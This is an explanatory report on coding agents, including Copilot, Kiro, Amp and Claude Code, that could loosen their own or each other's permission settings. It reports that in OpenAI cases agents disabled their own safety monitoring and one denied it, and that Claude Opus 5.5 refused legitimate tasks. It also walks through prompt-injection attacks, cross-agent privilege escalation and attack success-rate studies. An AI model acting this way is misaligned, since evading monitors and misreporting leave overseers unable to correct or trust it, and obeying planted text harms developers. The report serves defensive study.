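Since June 2026, administrators have been able to block auto-approval for a whole organisation. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes a central setting that stops VS Code and Copilot's command-line program from skipping approval prompts. VS Code has supported it since version 1.122. Because the organisation controls the setting, changing a project's settings file doesn't remove the block. It applies to people who have Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise through their organisation, but not to developers with individual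 plans.

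## What tests of other coding agents found

Copilot was one of several coding agents that could loosen their own restrictions. In August 2025, Rehberger published flaws of this kind in products from Microsoft, Sourcegraph and Amazon, and other researchers have found more since. The design fault was therefore common, but it is harder to establish how often such attacks succeed and whether real attackers use them.

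### Amp and Kiro

Sourcegraph's agent Amp could edit its own list of pre-approved commands, even though the list was outside the project. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger showed that planted text could also make Amp add a malicious MCP server, which it started immediately. He found the flaw in early July, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of his report. He published his findings on 5 August, according to Willison, a week before the Copilot post.

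Amazon has fixed the same fault in Kiro more than once. Rehberger reported it on 15 July 2025, the day Amazon released Kiro. He explained on Embrace The Red that Kiro could approve all its own terminal commands by editing the workspace settings file, or add an MCP server by editing another project file. Amazon fixed both problems by 5 August.

In February 2026, the security researchers Nicole Fishbein and Eran Segal reported another way to attack Kiro. Kiro also read a list of MCP servers from the user's home folder, and it could edit that list without asking. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a developer who asks Kiro to read a web page and approves the download. Instructions hidden in the page then make Kiro add a server to the list and start it, which runs the attacker's code. Kiro sometimes displayed a warning and asked the developer to approve the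 new configuration, but it loaded it whatever the developer answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts in the researchers' tests.

Amazon told them in April that it had fixed the flaw, but decided not to issue a CVE. It did issue one for a similar flaw that the security company Cymulate reported. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), versions of Kiro before 0.11 could write to files such as the project's task file, whose commands can run automatically when someone opens the folder. Rehberger had named that file as a risk in VS Code in August 2025.

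Fishbein notes that Kiro already protected some other files. A vendor that guards files one at a time has to identify every file that can run code or grant permissions, because an attacker can use any one the vendor missed.

### When one agent edits another's settings

An agent that can't change its own settings may still have them changed by another agent on the same computer. Rehberger raised this in the Copilot post and returned to it in September 2025, when he coined the term "cross-agent privilege escalation". In Willison's (2025) summary, which uses Copilot and Claude Code as examples, planted text makes one agent loosen the other's permissions, and the second agent can then loosen the first's. Willison wrote that sensibly designed agents could by then no longer change their own settings, but that running several agents together brought the problem back.

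In March 2026, Kaplan reported in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked even as agents got better at protecting their own settings. Any one vendor would find this hard to solve, since it would have to protect the configuration files of its competitors' products as well as its own.

### Claude Code and settings supplied by a repository

CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, resembles the Copilot flaw but works differently. *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, explains that a project could carry its own Claude Code settings, including some that approved the project's MCP servers automatically. An attacker could publish a repository (a shared project folder) containing both a malicious server and the settings that approved it. When a developer started Claude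 Code in that folder, the attacker's command ran before the developer could read the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

The attacker had put the settings in the repository beforehand, so Claude Code made no edit, and an approval prompt before edits would not have helped. The attack also didn't depend on prompt injection, because the model didn't have to follow any planted text. Claude Code accepted its permissions from a file inside the project, which was only one of Copilot's two design faults.

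Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before starting a project's MCP servers, even if the project's settings approve them.

Check Point had already reported that the same settings file could define commands that ran automatically when Claude Code started, and Anthropic had responded with a clearer warning. Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked for a way to run commands without the user's consent and found CVE-2025-59536. They later found that the file could also redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server, which exposed the user's access key before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code send nothing until the user decides.

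### Marzouk's survey

Over six months, Ari Marzouk found a set of flaws in AI-equipped editors that he named IDEsaster, after "IDE" (integrated development environment). The Hacker News reported that he had found over 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack methods worked on every editor he tested.

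Marzouk distinguishes an agent's own settings from the editor's ordinary settings. An agent's settings, such as the one Rehberger used, belong to one product, whose vendor can move or guard them. Ordinary settings can also make the editor run an attacker's program, without any change to the agent's permissions. CVE-2025-64660, another Copilot flaw, led to a similar result through a different configuration file.

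Ordinary settings also help explain why the same attacks worked on so many agents. Cursor, for example, is built on VS Code and inherited many of its features. Features that were reasonably safe when only a person could change the settings became risky once an agent could change them too.

The count of 30 vulnerabilities overstates the number of separate mistakes, since products that share an editor can share a flaw. Marzouk chose which products to test, and outsiders can't repeat all of his work because he withheld some details of the attacks. His survey is still the best evidence that the fault was widespread, because it covers products from many companies. It doesn't show how often an attack on any of them would succeed.

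### How often agents obeyed planted instructions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured success rates, which nobody had published for the Copilot flaw. They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They planted these in rule files, which tell coding agents how to write code for a project, and then asked Copilot and Cursor to rework the project according to the rules. These are the results for one of their five test projects:

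| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| Copilot in VS Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| Copilot in VS Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Attacks on Cursor with an automatically chosen model succeeded 66.9 to 84.1 percent of the time across the five projects. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if the command didn't finish the job. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90 percent of the successful attacks had done everything the attacker wanted.

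They also varied the developer's request and the planted text in 20 of the attacks on Cursor. Changing the request made little difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding for each version. The wording of the planted text mattered much more, and two of the changes cut the successes to one or none. These results partly answer whether the same planted text can work in different projects and with different requests, which the Copilot demonstrations left open. It can, but an attacker has to find wording that works.

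Liu and colleagues turned auto-approval on before they began, so the agents had no approval prompts to get around, and the experiment doesn't test whether they would change their own settings. The results are closer to the last step of Rehberger's attack, in which the model runs a command after the prompts have been turned off. Rule files probably made the attack easier too, because agents normally treat them as instructions. Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, and the models date from 2025.

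### The Auto Mode test

Vendors have since begun to replace some approval prompts with automated checks. Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe. Anthropic made Auto Mode the default in mid-August 2026. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had argued that combining model training, checks on incoming text and a classifier could reduce successful injections to about zero. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and the attacks' success rate against Auto Mode with Claude Opus 5 was 0.00 percent.

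Rehberger got a very different result on 26 August. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, written under the name wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported that a request to summarise a website led to the attacker's code running in 60 to 80 percent of attempts, though he described the sample as small.

Both figures can be right because Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of scenarios, whereas Rehberger designed one attack to get past Auto Mode. His rate measures how reliably that attack worked once he had found it, not how likely a typical attack is to succeed. His attack also made the harmful actions look like sensible steps in the task, which makes them harder for a classifier to recognise than an open order to do something dangerous.

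The evaluation's finding of no successful attacks also leaves some room for doubt. Running a scenario ten times shows whether the outcome is consistent, but it doesn't add new kinds of attack. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, all of them failing would still be compatible with about 4 percent of attacks succeeding, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose at random, because they can keep trying until they find an attack that works.

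### What people hide for agents on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for instructions that people had actually planted. They searched about 142.7 million issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from August 2025 to September 2026. They counted only text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives, and they reviewed the final candidates by hand. They found 2,281 cases of hidden text directed at AI:

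| Purpose of the hidden text | Cases |
|---|---|
| Coordinating or instructing a project's own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 |
| Restricting agents, identifying them or setting traps for them | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but many were carefully targeted. In 24 of the 43, the attacker addressed a particular agent that the project's maintainers ran, such as one that sorts new issues. In nine, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had studied how the project used it. The most common goal was to steal passwords or access keys, and the others were to use the agent for an unrelated job or to make it give a false verdict. Nakibly and Babo don't list changing an agent's own permissions as a goal.

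They also replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using fake tools that did nothing. Four of the models carried out none of the attacks, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model from OpenAI, followed eight of them at least in part. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test doesn't cover attacks that take several steps. The results suggest that current models resist many of the attacks people have planted so far, but companies may well choose small models like Luna for agents that read every new issue.

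The study can't show how common prompt injection is overall, because it excluded visible instructions and didn't search source code, where Rehberger put his injection. It also can't show whether any of the attacks succeeded against a real project.

The harmless hidden text may create a new weakness. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval or a skipped check for the project's agents to read. Anyone who can comment on the project can write a similar note, so if an agent doesn't check who wrote it, an outsider could grant an approval, much as Rehberger's planted text did through the settings file. Nakibly and Babo didn't check whether the agents verify the author, and they found no attack that copied a project's real notes.

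### The dispute over approval prompts

Researchers disagree about how far approval prompts can protect developers. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger proposed requiring developers to approve every edit before it is made, which would have interrupted his attacks on Copilot, Amp and Kiro. But this would produce many more prompts, and VS Code users were already turning on auto-approval without much thought. If the extra prompts annoyed developers enough that they turned them all off, they could be less safe than if fewer edits required approval.

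Michael Stepankin of GitHub hoped that better models would need fewer prompts. The replayed attacks give that hope some support, since four of the five models followed none of them. But Claude Opus 5.5 resisted partly by giving no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, so it didn't do the legitimate task either. It still refused six after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text. Rehberger's Auto Mode result also shows that a strong model with a classifier can fail against an attacker who has studied it.

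Marzouk assumes that an attacker will eventually control the agent, and concludes that the surrounding software has to limit the damage. Fishbein reaches a similar conclusion from Kiro, where the developer approved only the download of a web page. She argues that the platform must block dangerous actions even when the model tries to take them. Rehberger now also warns that Auto Mode is no substitute for running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

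Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that isolation also has a gap. They told Cursor to write the attacker's commands into a program's source code, and the resulting code contained malicious patterns in 277 of 314 tests. Such commands run when the developer next starts the program, without a prompt from the agent. Isolation doesn't help if the developer starts the program outside the isolated environment. Somebody still has to review the code, but they can do so once it is finished instead of answering a prompt every few minutes.

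These measures work best together. Better models make attacks fail more often, and a few well-chosen approval prompts give an attentive developer a chance to stop one. Only limits that the agent can't change still work when both the model and the developer make mistakes.

Those limits may matter even without an attacker. In his Kiro post, Rehberger predicted that agents would one day read their own documentation, learn how to approve their own commands and do so to finish a task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Unlike Rehberger's demonstrations, these cases involved no reported attacker, and OpenAI had not determined the cause, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled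 their own safety monitors* (2026).
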